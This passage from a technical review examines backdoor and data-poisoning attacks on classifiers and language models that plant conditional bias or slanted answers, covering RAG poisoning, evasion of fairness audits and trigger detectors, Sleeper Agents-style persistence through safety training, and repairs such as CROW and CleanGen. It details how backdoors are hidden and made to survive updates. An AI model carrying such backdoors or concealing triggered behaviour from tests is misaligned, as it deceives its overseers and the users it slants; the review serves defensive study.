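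*Bias Amplification in RAG* (2025) describes the other attack of this kind, the Bias Retrieval Reward Attack (BRRA). The attacker adds crafted documents to the collection and manipulates the vectors so that the search finds those documents more often. The attacker then turns the model's biased answers into new documents and adds these too, so each round of answers supplies material for the next. The paper reports that this significantly amplified the models' bias. The result is weaker evidence about attackers who can only contribute documents, because changing how the search represents documents requires more access than posting a page does. This limitation applies even though *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey, describes BRRA as working largely without knowledge of the system's internals.

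Retrieval has no equivalent of the 250-document threshold. If a system passes five documents to the model, three high-scoring planted ones would be the majority, whether the collection holds a thousand documents or a billion. Planted documents compete mainly with others that answer the same question. One may be enough to slant answers on an obscure subject, but a subject with many good documents would require more, or an altered encoder that ranks the planted ones higher.

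Planted documents alone do not meet the definition of data poisoning, since they leave the model's weights unchanged. The bias starts when the system indexes the documents and ends when someone removes them, unless the model's answers have entered the collection, as they do in BRRA. A developer can also trace a slanted answer to its source by logging the documents supplied to the model for each answer. After poisoned training, the influence of the 250 documents is spread through billions of weights, and deleting them from the dataset has no effect until the developer retrains the model.

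## Why fairness audits and backdoor detectors miss conditional bias

A fairness audit measures a model on the inputs the auditor happens to have, so a conditional bias affects the result only as often as its trigger occurs among them. The invented comment filter from the background had a gap between groups of 1 point on clean inputs and 59 points on triggered ones. If a share *r* of the test comments contains the trigger, the overall gap is:

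Overall gap = (1 − r) × 1 + r × 59 points

When 1% of comments contain the trigger, the gap rises only from 1.0 to about 1.6 points. Even an auditor who knew the exact clean gap would need about 41,000 comments per group for an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the usual 5% significance level.

A rarer trigger may not occur in the test data. If a fraction *r* of inputs contain the trigger, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* random inputs is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. If one input in 10,000 has the trigger, the auditor needs about 30,000 inputs for a 95% chance of seeing one. A filter with 90% accuracy would also make about 3,000 ordinary mistakes on those inputs, and a triggered mistake would look like any other.

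An auditor could try possible triggers, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000³, or 1.25 × 10¹⁴, three-token sequences. A program that tested a million per second would need about four years to test each one once, and it would have to test each on comments about several groups. Topic triggers are easier to list because there are far fewer topics than strings, but the auditor then has to judge whether the answers on each topic are slanted.

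### What each check examines

Apart from testing the model's answers, a defender can inspect the training data or search the finished model for a trigger.

| Check | Input | Computation | Output | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness audit on clean data | The model, and labelled test data sorted by group | Error rates and selection rates for each group | Gaps between groups | The test data lacks the trigger |
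| Data filter, such as spectral signatures or activation clustering | The training data, and a model trained on it | How each example's internal representation differs from others with the same label | A list of examples to delete | The poison resembles genuine data, or the defender has only the finished model |
| Trigger inversion | The model's weights and a few clean inputs | The pattern that best forces those inputs into one output | A suspected trigger and a verdict | The real trigger works on only some of the inputs |

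Fendley and colleagues accordingly use one measure for how well poisoned data escapes detection and another for how well a poisoned model does.

Xue and colleagues audited a BadFair model on clean comments with two standard fairness measures, the gaps between groups in how often the model gives the positive label (the demographic parity difference) and in the true positive rate.

The attack raised the first fairness measure from 14.3 to 18.5 points and the second from 7.4 to 8.2. Subpopulation poisoning, which has no trigger, raised them to 35.2 and 57.9. The 4.2-point rise in the first measure is not negligible, but an auditor would normally have no unpoisoned copy of the model for comparison. A gap of 18.5 points would hardly look suspicious, since even the clean model had a gap of 14.3.

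### Filters on the training data

Activation clustering and spectral signatures both rely on the values in a network's last hidden layer. Activation clustering splits the examples with each label into two clusters and treats one of them, typically the smaller, as possible poison. Spectral signatures finds the direction *v* in which the examples with one label vary most, then scores each example by its distance from the average in that direction:

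score(x) = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)²

Here R(x) is the network's representation of example x, and R̄ is the average representation for x's label. The defender deletes the examples with the highest scores. This can work on an ordinary backdoor, because the trigger overrides the rest of the input and gives all the poisoned examples the same strong feature.

Subpopulation poison has no such shared feature because it consists of ordinary examples from a group, given false labels. Jagielski and colleagues tested both filters on the worst-hit cluster in the UTKFace photographs and in a set of film reviews. The last two columns show target damage in percentage points.

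| Data | Filter | Poison found | Training data deleted | Damage before | Damage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Activation clustering | 100% | 25.7% | 22.2 | 18.8 |
| Faces | Spectral signatures | 45.0% | 15% | 22.2 | 29.0 |
| Reviews | Activation clustering | 44.7% | 31.1% | 50.6 | 47.7 |
| Reviews | Spectral signatures | 13.3% | 15% | 50.6 | 51.7 |

Spectral signatures did slightly worse than chance on the reviews, since deleting 15% of the data at random would catch about 15% of the poison. Activation clustering found all the poison among the faces, but it also deleted so many genuine examples that the group's accuracy barely recovered.

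Jagielski and colleagues also tried two filters designed for poison that lowers overall accuracy. TRIM trains a model, removes the examples with the highest loss, and repeats. SEVER removes examples with an unusual influence on the training updates. Both filters received the exact number of poisoned examples, which a real developer would not know.

On faces, TRIM and SEVER worked better on average than the researchers' summary suggests. With two poisoned examples for every genuine one, TRIM cut the average damage to four badly hit clusters from 33 points to about 12, and SEVER cut it to about 18. But the results varied widely between clusters. TRIM eliminated 48 points of damage in one and increased the damage in another from 24 to 26. TRIM was much less useful on the film reviews, where it did nothing for one model and reduced the damage to another by only about 8%.

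TRIM can fail because it assumes that the points the model fits badly are the poisoned ones. Jagielski and colleagues illustrate this with three groups of 20 points each, adding 30 poisoned points to the second group. The false labels outnumber the true ones in that group, so the model learns the false labels and has a high loss on that group's genuine points. TRIM then deletes those genuine points, which makes the attack stronger.

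### Why trigger inversion misses BadFair

Trigger inversion doesn't need the training data. For each possible target class y_t, the defender searches for the pattern *t* that minimises the average loss on a few clean inputs from other classes:

min over t of (1/n) Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ ⊕ t), y_t)

If a short pattern moves nearly all inputs into one class, the model probably has a backdoor. But the defender still has to rule out ordinary words with a strong meaning, since adding "dreadful" to a film review would push even a clean classifier towards "negative".

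Xue and colleagues tested two such detectors, PICCOLO and DBS, on models trained to recognise toxic comments. For each of three attacks, they built 50 clean and 50 backdoored models and gave the detectors 20 clean comments per class. One of the attacks, RIPPLES, uses rare words as its trigger, and another uses a sentence structure.

| Attack | Detector | Backdoored models caught | Clean models wrongly flagged | Accuracy |
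|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIPPLES | PICCOLO | 49 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 97% |
| RIPPLES | DBS | 50 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 99% |
| Sentence structure | PICCOLO | 45 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 94% |
| Sentence structure | DBS | 46 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 96% |
| BadFair | PICCOLO | 6 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 54% |
| BadFair | DBS | 9 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 58% |

PICCOLO caught only 12% of the BadFair models and DBS only 18%. Their accuracy scores make them look better than this, because a detector that always answered "clean" would score 50%. If a model is equally likely to be clean or to contain BadFair, a pass from PICCOLO lowers the chance of a backdoor only from 50% to about 48%. An alarm is more informative, since most of the few models that the detectors flagged in these tests did have a backdoor.

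The detectors fail because they are designed on the assumption that a trigger has much the same effect on every input. Suppose a detector searches for a trigger using 20 toxic comments, five of them about the target group. An ordinary trigger would cause the model to label nearly all 20 "harmless". The trigger in the background example succeeds on 70% of comments about the target group and 11% of the others, so it would change the label on only about five of the 20. Even if the search tried the exact trigger, the average loss would stay high, and the optimiser would move on to another pattern. If only 2% of toxic comments concerned the target group, about two-thirds of 20-comment samples would contain none.

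According to Xue and colleagues, BadFair breaks the assumption of linear separability. A detector can look for a word that always moves an input's representation towards the target class. But BadFair's trigger has its full effect only in combination with the targeted group, so a detector that examines the word alone underestimates its effect.

They then changed PICCOLO to search for a trigger separately for each group within each class. This version correctly classified 14 of 20 models, half of which had a backdoor. Random guessing would do at least as well about 6% of the time, so the result is promising but weak. The method also depends on searching the right groups. Rose and colleagues formed 4,338 census groups, and searching all of them for two classes would take 8,676 separate optimisations, each of which could produce a false alarm.

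### Reconstructing triggers in language models

Trigger inversion is harder for a language model that writes free text, because the defender doesn't have a short list of classes to use as possible targets. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, developed a method at Microsoft that requires neither the trigger nor the planted behaviour. It relies on backdoored models memorising their poisoned examples. The method has four steps:

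1. The defender gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message, and collects 510 continuations with different sampling settings. Backdoored models often respond with whole poisoned examples, including the trigger.
2. A program groups similar continuations and extracts the pieces of text that recur in the largest group.
3. It cuts those pieces into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each candidate in front of ordinary prompts, and keeps the ten with the lowest loss.
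4. It checks whether any of the ten changes the model's answers substantially.

The loss in the third step combines three signs that a trigger is present:

Loss(x) = average over prompts of [γ L_attention + δ L_entropy + ζ L_divergence]

L_attention measures how much the model attends to the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt. It is low for a trigger because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. L_entropy is low when the output becomes more predictable. L_divergence is low when the candidate makes the model's usual answer unlikely. The weights γ, δ and ζ balance the three terms.

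Bullwinkel and colleagues detected 36 of 41 models that had learned to give one fixed response to a fixed trigger. In the other five, the trigger either did not emerge from the leaked text or did not reach the top ten candidates. The method wrongly flagged none of 13 clean models, though with so few, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. It also found a working trigger in five of six models that wrote insecure code after a trigger.

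The defender does not always need the exact trigger. In the smallest model, which had 270 million parameters, a single token of a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, so an incomplete reconstruction could still expose it. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that a poisoner could train the model to ignore incomplete triggers.

They also compared their method with two earlier ones. BAIT reconstructs the planted response instead of the trigger, and ICLScan checks how easily examples in the prompt can induce a new backdoor. On Llama-3.1-8B models with a fixed response, the detection rates were 83% for the new method, 77% for BAIT and 42% for ICLScan. BAIT works only if the response is fixed, and ICLScan requires the defender to know the planted behaviour.

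### Topic triggers and slanted answers

In the Microsoft study, Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test whether their scanner detects a backdoor that produces a slanted opinion about a topic. They focused on fixed triggers and left out those that depend on context. Microsoft says in its public summary, *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), that the scanner works best when the response is fixed and that it requires the model's files. An outside auditor therefore could not use it on a model available only through a company's online service.

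The scanner will probably do worse on topics. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried it on their own backdoor and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised the poisoned examples. Even if a model did leak such examples, a politician's name might recur in them, but a subject such as abortion can be discussed in many different words.

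The loss would be unreliable too. A model has to draw on a politician's name to answer a question about that politician, so L_attention would be high for a real topic trigger. A slanted answer isn't necessarily more predictable than a fair one, and putting a politician's name in front of a cake recipe would also change a clean model's answer. The final step would need a way to score slant. Bullwinkel and colleagues scored only fixed responses and insecure code, though they note that others could add more measures.

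Some triggers are even harder for such a scanner to reconstruct. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites backdoors that respond to several short strings spread across a conversation, or to fine-tuning the model. The leakage step also can't recover a trigger that was never in the training data, such as the year 1984 in the *Terminator* experiment.

Haselhorst and colleagues developed a detector better suited to topics. It compares the suspect model with a reference model as follows:

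1. The auditor takes a public model believed to be clean and trains it to reproduce the suspect's internal values on about 10,000 ordinary prompts.
2. Those prompts rarely or never contain the trigger, so the reference learns the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour.
3. The auditor runs both models on a wider set of prompts and measures how much their internal values differ on each:

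score(x) = Σ over layers of [1 − cos(h_reference(x), h_suspect(x))]

Here h is a model's list of internal values at one layer, and the cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. Prompts near the trigger's topic may also score highly, which would let the auditor find the topic without guessing the exact trigger.

The researchers ranked 518 groups of ten prompts by score. The z-values below show how many standard deviations a group's score lies above that of harmless prompts. The ranking score is 1 if the most relevant groups come first.

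| Hidden behaviour | Condition | Triggered prompts (z) | Near misses (z) | Ranking score | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slant towards economic redistribution | User claims a federal job and asks for a policy view | 7.0 | 3.7 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Sexist replies | Openly racist prompt | 10.4 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| Quoting a villain | Obsession with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
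| Possible censorship in Qwen2.5 | Sensitive questions about China | 5.0 | −0.3 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Possible censorship in DeepSeek | Sensitive questions about China | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

These results directly address slanted and prejudiced answers, which the Microsoft study does not. They are probably a little optimistic. A real auditor would not have the triggered prompts used to calculate the z-values, so the ranking score is the better guide. The researchers also deliberately placed a few groups near the triggers, and an AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, decided which groups counted as relevant.

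The political slant had the lowest z-value and ranking score of the four backdoors that Haselhorst and colleagues planted themselves. It was also the only one that explicitly required two conditions, so it most resembles BadFair's combination of trigger and group. The two Chinese models had even weaker signals. The comparison cannot show whether anyone deliberately installed those models' behaviour, because any difference in training could affect the score. Even in a clean model, about 26 of the 518 groups would fall in the top 5%, so a person has to read the highest-ranked prompts and decide which look suspicious.

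Haselhorst and colleagues also tested a poisoner who knows about the detector and trains the suspect model to keep its internal values close to the public model's. They conclude that hiding the backdoor weakens it. In one setting, the backdoor activated on 48% of triggered prompts, down from 100%, while the group of prompts about Harry Potter fell from 1st to 31st in the detector's ranking. A poisoner who wants to sway opinion might accept a slant in half of those answers, even though that rate would be too low for a backdoor that has to work every time. Hiding the backdoor this way requires control of the training, and the researchers tried it on only one backdoor.

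The detector is of little use when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because such strings have no neighbouring topics. It could therefore complement Microsoft's scanner. However, it requires the model's weights and a clean reference, and Haselhorst and colleagues tested it only on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

Other attempts to read triggers from a model's internals face the same shortage of triggered prompts. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that internal features separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. However, the researchers already knew the triggers, which were fixed strings that switched the output to French or German. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* searches for topic triggers without any triggered prompts by finding internal changes that make the model perform the hidden action, then interpreting what those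 changes represent. This method worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better detectors may close some of these gaps, but *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) uses cryptography to prove that someone who controls training can plant a backdoor that no efficient algorithm can detect. The proof has two versions, which differ in what the defender can inspect.

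In the first version, the defender can only submit inputs and see the outputs. The attacker uses a digital signature scheme, in which only the holder of a secret key can produce valid signatures but anyone can check one. The attacker adds a signature check to an ordinary classifier *f*:

- f̃(x) = the attacker's chosen output, if x contains a valid signature
- f̃(x) = f(x), otherwise

The attacker can use the key to hide a signature in an input, for example by making tiny changes to the pixels of a photograph. A defender who found an input on which f̃ and *f* disagreed would have forged a signature, which is computationally infeasible if the scheme is secure. Someone who could read the model's code might still notice the signature check.

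In the second version, the defender can see everything, including the weights and the training data. The proof covers certain methods based on random features, which draw part of the model at random and then train the rest. The attacker runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data but replaces the random numbers with ones that have a hidden structure. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can distinguish them from random numbers.

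Some backdoors can still be detected despite the theorem, as both detectors showed by catching almost all of the RIPPLES models. The second version of the theorem applies to particular learning methods, and a client could block that form of the attack by supplying the random numbers. Neither version suits a topic trigger, because ordinary users could not produce the signature or the secret change to the input. An attacker who could alter inputs could still discriminate by choosing whose inputs to alter, as with an ordinary backdoor.

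A poisoner who only contributes data has less power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers poisoning in which the rule that defines the trigger affects training only through the labels of the examples. For the backdoor to work, training must learn this rule from the labelled examples *S*. A defender with an equally large labelled sample could therefore run the same training and use the resulting model to recognise triggers:

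h_S(x) = B(Train(S), x)

Here B indicates whether the trained model shows the planted behaviour on input x. The reconstructed rule h_S has the same error rates as the backdoor. If the rule is too hard to learn, poisoning can't install it.

Kaneko tested four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the trigger depended on one secret position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together. When the secret was designed to be computationally hard to learn, both stayed at chance.

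The result does not solve the auditor's problem, because the defender needs examples already labelled as triggered or clean. Kaneko distinguishes reconstructing a trigger rule from detecting that a backdoor exists, and acknowledges that a poisoner can make triggered inputs hard to obtain. Kaneko suggests that in practice such examples come from deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour or from investigations after an incident.

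B also has to recognise the planted behaviour, which is harder when that behaviour is a slanted answer. Kaneko's experiments used a fixed sentence, which a program can match exactly, but a judge of political slant will sometimes be wrong. If a share η of the labels is wrong at random, the general bound on the number of examples rises by a factor of 1/(1 − 2η)². A judge that errs on 20% of answers would require about 2.8 times as many examples.

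## Whether later training or deliberate repair removes the bias

A developer can remove a backdoor without finding it. People who download a model often train it further on their own data, which may erase the planted behaviour by accident, and several repair methods work without knowing the trigger. But a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't measure PBias after the repair, so it is hard to tell whether the bias is gone.

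### Why further training may or may not erase a backdoor

Neural networks tend to lose old skills when they learn new ones, because the same weights serve both. This effect, called catastrophic forgetting, should apply to a backdoor as much as to any other learned behaviour. But the new training data normally doesn't contain the trigger, so no example penalises the model for responding to it.

A linear model shows what decides the outcome. Suppose the output is f = w · x, where x stands for the input's features and w for the weights. One training step on a clean example with the correct output y changes the weights by −η(f − y)x, where η is the learning rate. If t stands for the trigger's features, the model's response to the trigger changes by:

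t · Δw = −η (f − y)(t · x)

The factor t · x measures how much the trigger has in common with the clean example. If they share nothing, the response to the trigger stays the same however long the training lasts. Otherwise it grows or shrinks. The size of the change also depends on the error f − y, so a model that already does the new task well hardly changes.

Real networks aren't linear, but the formula suggests that a bias triggered by a rare string should survive ordinary training better than one triggered by a topic, provided the new data includes fair writing on that topic. The pretraining experiments gave mixed results. Clean fine-tuning removed most of the planted preference for a company in the study of web comments, but it did not remove the preferences that Zhang and colleagues planted.

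### Sleeper Agents and later tests

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, is the best-known evidence that backdoors can last. They trained language models to behave normally until a trigger appeared and then pursue harmful aims, and afterwards gave the models standard safety training. As *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, recounts, the backdoors could survive three kinds of it:

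- supervised fine-tuning, which trains on examples of good answers
- reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer
- adversarial training, which looks for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well on them

Adversarial training sometimes taught backdoored models to recognise their triggers more precisely. The models then passed safety tests but kept the backdoor. The training prompts probably teach a model to tell the real trigger from similar inputs, as the correctly labelled examples in BadFair do.

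Later tests had more mixed results. In *CROW*, Min, Pham and colleagues (2024) planted five kinds of backdoor in three open chat models, using 500 poisoned instructions each time. One kind was modelled on *Sleeper Agents*, and another on the virtual prompt injection of Yan and colleagues. The backdoors made the models either slant the sentiment of their answers or refuse to answer. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 100 clean examples. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded before and after this fine-tuning for three of the five kinds.

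| Model | Planted behaviour | Sleeper type | Virtual prompt injection | BadNets type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Slant | 5.1 / 0.0 | 13.8 / 0.0 | 65.0 / 21.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | Refusal | 54.9 / 20.4 | 99.0 / 76.8 | 94.5 / 98.5 |
| Llama-2-13B | Slant | 13.2 / 0.0 | 81.7 / 51.8 | 74.5 / 24.3 |
| Llama-2-13B | Refusal | 92.7 / 52.8 | 90.9 / 1.1 | 91.5 / 85.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Slant | 9.3 / 0.6 | 72.7 / 20.1 | 92.3 / 99.5 |
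| Mistral-7B | Refusal | 58.3 / 52.2 | 92.4 / 59.0 | 92.1 / 92.3 |

Across all 30 combinations of model, behaviour and attack, fine-tuning brought the success rate below 5% in six and raised it in eight, by at most 7 percentage points. It weakened the Sleeper-type backdoor in every case, but the slanting form had hardly worked beforehand, and the refusal form still succeeded on 20% to 53% of triggered inputs. These figures show that persistence varies greatly with the model and the planted behaviour. The fine-tuning used only a hundred examples, so the effect of a long run remains unknown from these results.

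### A fairness backdoor built to survive updates

Luo and Shu tested whether backdoors that make a model fail one group persist through later training. They planted TrojFair, BadFair and an attack of their own in LLaVA-v1.5-7B, which reads images and text, and then updated the model twice on more images of the same general kind. With skin lesions, for example, each stage covered different parts of the body. The table shows PBias in points when the updates used LoRA.

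| Attack | Skin: at release | Skin: after one update | Skin: after two | X-rays: at release | X-rays: after one update | X-rays: after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojFair | 64.3 | 16.2 | 8.8 | 34.1 | 10.8 | 5.7 |
| BadFair | 55.7 | 9.5 | 6.4 | 32.1 | 6.3 | 2.6 |
| New attack | 49.2 | 30.0 | 30.9 | 22.7 | 17.0 | 14.4 |

Two other update methods, both designed to limit forgetting, gave similar results. Ordinary updates therefore removed most of the effect of the older attacks, which weren't designed to last. The new attack started weaker but kept more than half of its PBias.

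During training, the attacker shapes the model's internal representations as well as its answers. Representations of triggered images from the non-target group stay close to those of their clean versions, while those from the target group move away from their clean versions and cluster together. The attacker expects later training to disturb this structure less than it disturbs the final step from representation to answer. Before release, the attacker also simulates later training by repeatedly updating the model on related clean data and adjusting the trigger so that it still works.

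Both parts seem to help. After two updates on the skin images, PBias was 18.4 without rehearsal, 24.2 without representation shaping, and 30.9 with both.

The form of the trigger mattered even more. The main version spread a faint pattern over the whole image. When Luo and Shu used a small patch instead, only 9.5 points of PBias remained, about the same as for TrojFair. They don't say which form of trigger they used in their versions of TrojFair and BadFair. If those used patches, as most of the original TrojFair experiments did, much of the new attack's advantage could come from the form of its trigger.

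### How far the persistence result can be trusted

The new attack requires control of the original training, so someone who only contributes data could not carry it out. The attacker must also guess what the victim will use the model for. The guess was good here because the attacker's data and the victim's came from separate parts of the same collection. When Luo and Shu tried the backdoor on HIBA, a skin-image dataset from a different group of patients, PBias after the updates was only 4.8 in LLaVA and 8.8 in the smaller DeepSeek-VL-1.3B.

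Luo and Shu support the claim that the attack is hard to notice by stressing that accuracy on clean skin images was above 95% and CBias below 1.5 points, but these figures were measured after two updates. At release, when a hospital would decide whether to use the model, accuracy was 78.9% and CBias was 8.4 points. On chest X-rays, the released model was right only 34.8% of the time. The older attacks gave almost the same accuracy, so the low accuracy isn't specific to the new method, but few hospitals would choose such a model. CBias on the X-rays also reached 11.3 points after one of the updates.

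The samples are small. Most of the percentages for the final skin test fit a set of 77 images of women and 133 of men, so the 30.9 has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. The 30.9 is still clearly above zero, but TrojFair's 8.8 is close to what chance could produce. The BadFair percentages don't fit a test set of that size, so the researchers probably calculated them differently.

One sentence in the experiment's description says that 10% of the data was poisoned "at each stage". If that included the victim's updates, each update would have planted the backdoor again. The steep decline of the older attacks suggests that the updates were clean, as the stated assumptions require.

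Further training made the bias much worse in DeepSeek-VL, where PBias on skin images rose from 12.0 points at release to 69.8 after two updates. The published percentages for the updated model correspond to correct answers on 3 of 77 triggered images of women and 98 of 133 of men. The backdoor had looked weak at release because the trigger caused errors on images of both sexes, but the updates restored accuracy only for men.

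Luo and Shu also tested experience replay, in which a developer mixes old training examples into each update to prevent forgetting. With replay, PBias after two updates was 71.3 points, compared with 58 to 69 for the other update methods. They conclude that whatever protects old knowledge also protects the backdoor. This is plausible, but the figures for the other methods don't match the main results, where the same methods, dataset and model gave 28 to 33 points. The comparison may show that replay strengthens the backdoor somewhat, but not by how much. It is also unclear whether the replayed examples included poisoned ones. If they did, replay poisoned the model further, which wouldn't happen to a hospital that replayed only its own records.

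### Four repairs

Deliberate repairs differ in what they change, and so in who can use them.

| Repair | What it changes | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | Removes parts of the network that clean inputs hardly use, then trains the rest | The weights and some clean data |
| Consistency training (CROW) | Adjusts the weights so that internal values change smoothly from layer to layer | The weights and about 100 clean examples |
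| Comparison with a reference model (CleanGen) | Replaces suspicious tokens while the model writes, and leaves its weights alone | Token probabilities from the model, and a second model that doesn't share its backdoor |
| Retraining on filtered data | Deletes suspected poison and trains the model again | The original training data and the means to repeat the training |

### Fine-pruning

Fine-pruning builds on Gu and colleagues' observation in BadNets that some neurons became active only when the trigger was present. If a backdoor depends on such neurons, a defender can find and remove the neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs, then fine-tune the rest of the network to recover lost accuracy. The method works less well if the backdoor uses neurons that clean inputs also activate.

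*CleanGen* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compares the defense it introduces with plain fine-tuning on five backdoored language models. It measures helpfulness by each model's score out of 10 on MT-bench, a set of test conversations.

| Planted behaviour | Success, no repair (%) | After fine-tuning (%) | After fine-pruning (%) | Helpfulness, no repair | After fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
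| Slanted sentiment | 35 | 26 | 12 | 5.08 | 4.20 |
| Inserted code | 45 | 38 | 9 | 5.02 | 4.16 |
| Promotion of a brand | 20 | 0 | 0 | 6.10 | 3.76 |
| Harmful answers, several turns | 65 | 76 | 2 | 6.31 | 4.70 |
| Harmful answers, single turn | 77 | 12 | 11 | 5.81 | 4.03 |

Fine-pruning weakened every backdoor but reduced the models' helpfulness by 17% to 38%. This loss was avoidable in the brand case, where plain fine-tuning removed the backdoor without reducing helpfulness.

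Luo and Shu tested fine-pruning against their own attack. Removing 30% of the units after two updates lowered PBias from 14.6 points to 5.7, and the attack's success rate on triggered images of the target group fell from 94.8% to 76.6%. The starting PBias of 14.6 is about half the value in the main results, so this test may have used another model. Luo and Shu call the remaining 5.7 points practically harmful because a fairness audit would typically flag a gap of that size. But an audit without the trigger would miss that gap, and by the same standard it would have flagged the 8.4-point CBias the model had at release.

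### Retraining on filtered data

Filtering is the only one of the four repairs that deals with the cause, and it helps only if it catches enough of the poison. In the pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor and 100 did not. If those numbers hold, a filter has to catch at least 60% of 250 poisoned documents to get down to 100. A filter that caught 45% of 500 would leave 275, still enough to plant the backdoor. Spectral signatures, one such filter, caught no more than 45% of the subpopulation poison that Jagielski and colleagues tested.

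The filter did little against Luo and Shu's attack. At release, it lowered the success rate on the target group from 63.7% to 57.7%. After two updates, PBias was 16.1 points with the filter and 14.6 without. However, the test doesn't reflect the scenario very well, because the poison is in the attacker's data, which the attacker has no reason to filter. A victim who downloads the finished model can filter only their own data, which is already clean.

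### CROW

CROW assumes that a trigger causes abrupt changes as information passes through a network's layers. Min and colleagues measured this as:

L_cons = average over tokens and layers of [1 − cos(H_l, H_{l−1})]

Here H_l is the list of internal values for a token at layer l. The cosine is 1 when two successive layers' values point in the same direction, so a smooth passage through the network gives a low L_cons. The repair repeats three steps:

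1. The defender runs clean text through the model and finds out which small changes to the numbers representing that text would raise L_cons most.
2. The defender makes those changes, as a stand-in for the unknown trigger.
3. Training adjusts the weights to lower L_cons on the altered input while still predicting the clean text correctly. The loss is L_LM + α L_cons, where L_LM is the usual language-modelling loss and α sets the strength of the repair.

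The reasoning is that small disturbances can grow from layer to layer. A disturbance that grew by 10% at each of 32 layers would end up about 21 times its original size. If training keeps the growth per layer near zero, a trigger can't move the output far.

CROW brought the success rate below 5% in 26 of the 30 combinations described above, including all six with the Sleeper-type backdoor. The highest remaining rate was 25%. Each repair took less than four minutes on one graphics processor.

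In one of the failed cases, Min and colleagues reduced the rate from 19.6% to below 3% by raising α. They could tell this was necessary because they had the trigger. A defender without it would have to guess the right α, and setting it too high makes the model less useful. In a code-writing model, helpfulness fell from 3.95 to 3.23 when they doubled α from 5.5 to 11.

CROW also preserves helpfulness less well than it appears to. In Llama-2-7B with a planted slant, CROW raised the average helpfulness score from 2.5 to 3.8, but plain fine-tuning on the same number of clean examples raised it to 5.3. Poisoning had damaged these models, and CROW's extra penalty evidently prevented much of the recovery.

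### CleanGen

CleanGen works while the model is writing. For each token x_t, a second model, called the reference, supplies its own probability, and the program computes:

s_t = P_suspect(x_t | text so far) / P_reference(x_t | text so far)

If s_t is 20 or more, the program replaces the token with one from the reference model. To save time, the suspect model generates four tokens before the reference model checks them together.

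On the five backdoors in the fine-pruning comparison, CleanGen lowered attack success rates to between 0% and 3%, and helpfulness never fell by more than 0.04 points. Generating text took 30% longer on average. Li and colleagues also found that the reference model doesn't have to be clean, since attack success rates stayed at 5% or below when its backdoor differed from the suspect model's.

A poisoner could get a slant past CleanGen by building it entirely from words that a fair model also uses reasonably often. A probability can't exceed 1, so with this threshold CleanGen never replaces a token whose probability under the reference model is above 5%. If a fair model would call a health plan "expensive" 10% of the time, a poisoned model could use the word every time and score only 10, which is below the threshold. The slants tested so far evidently relied on some less likely words, and once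 CleanGen has replaced one of those, the rest of the answer continues from fairer wording.

### Both methods on slanted models

Das and colleagues applied CROW and CleanGen to the slanted Llama-2-7B models from their comparison of five attacks. The next table shows results for the negative slants without concatenation, averaged over all topics and poisoning rates. The unpoisoned model scored 0.13 for negativity and 0.46 on MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test.

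| Attack | Trigger | Negativity, no repair | After CROW | After CleanGen | MMLU, no repair | After CROW | After CleanGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBA | Tokens | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| EmbedX | Tokens | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Virtual prompt injection | Topic | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| SFT | Topic | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
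| DPO | Topic | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.46 |

The last column for SFT and DPO is recalculated from the individual results. The paper gives averages of 0.24, which can't be right because the individual results lie between 0.44 and 0.47.

CROW failed against virtual prompt injection, the strongest of the five attacks. With 5% of the data poisoned, it lowered average negativity from 0.40 to 0.33, but with all the data poisoned, negativity rose from 0.39 to 0.46. The worst case was a model slanted against Joe Biden with concatenated answers, where negativity rose from 0.45 to 0.67. Min and colleagues had used CROW to reduce the attack's success rate to below 1% in all their tests, but those tests used less poison, and they acknowledge that they evaluated CROW mainly on backdoors with known triggers.

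CROW may have failed on questions about Biden partly because they are ordinary inputs, which pass through the layers smoothly and leave it nothing to correct. Other factors must also matter, because CROW removed a topic-triggered slant of similar strength, lowering the average negativity of the SFT models from 0.42 to 0.11 when all the data was poisoned. The two attacks differed in both training text and training settings, so the experiment can't identify the cause.

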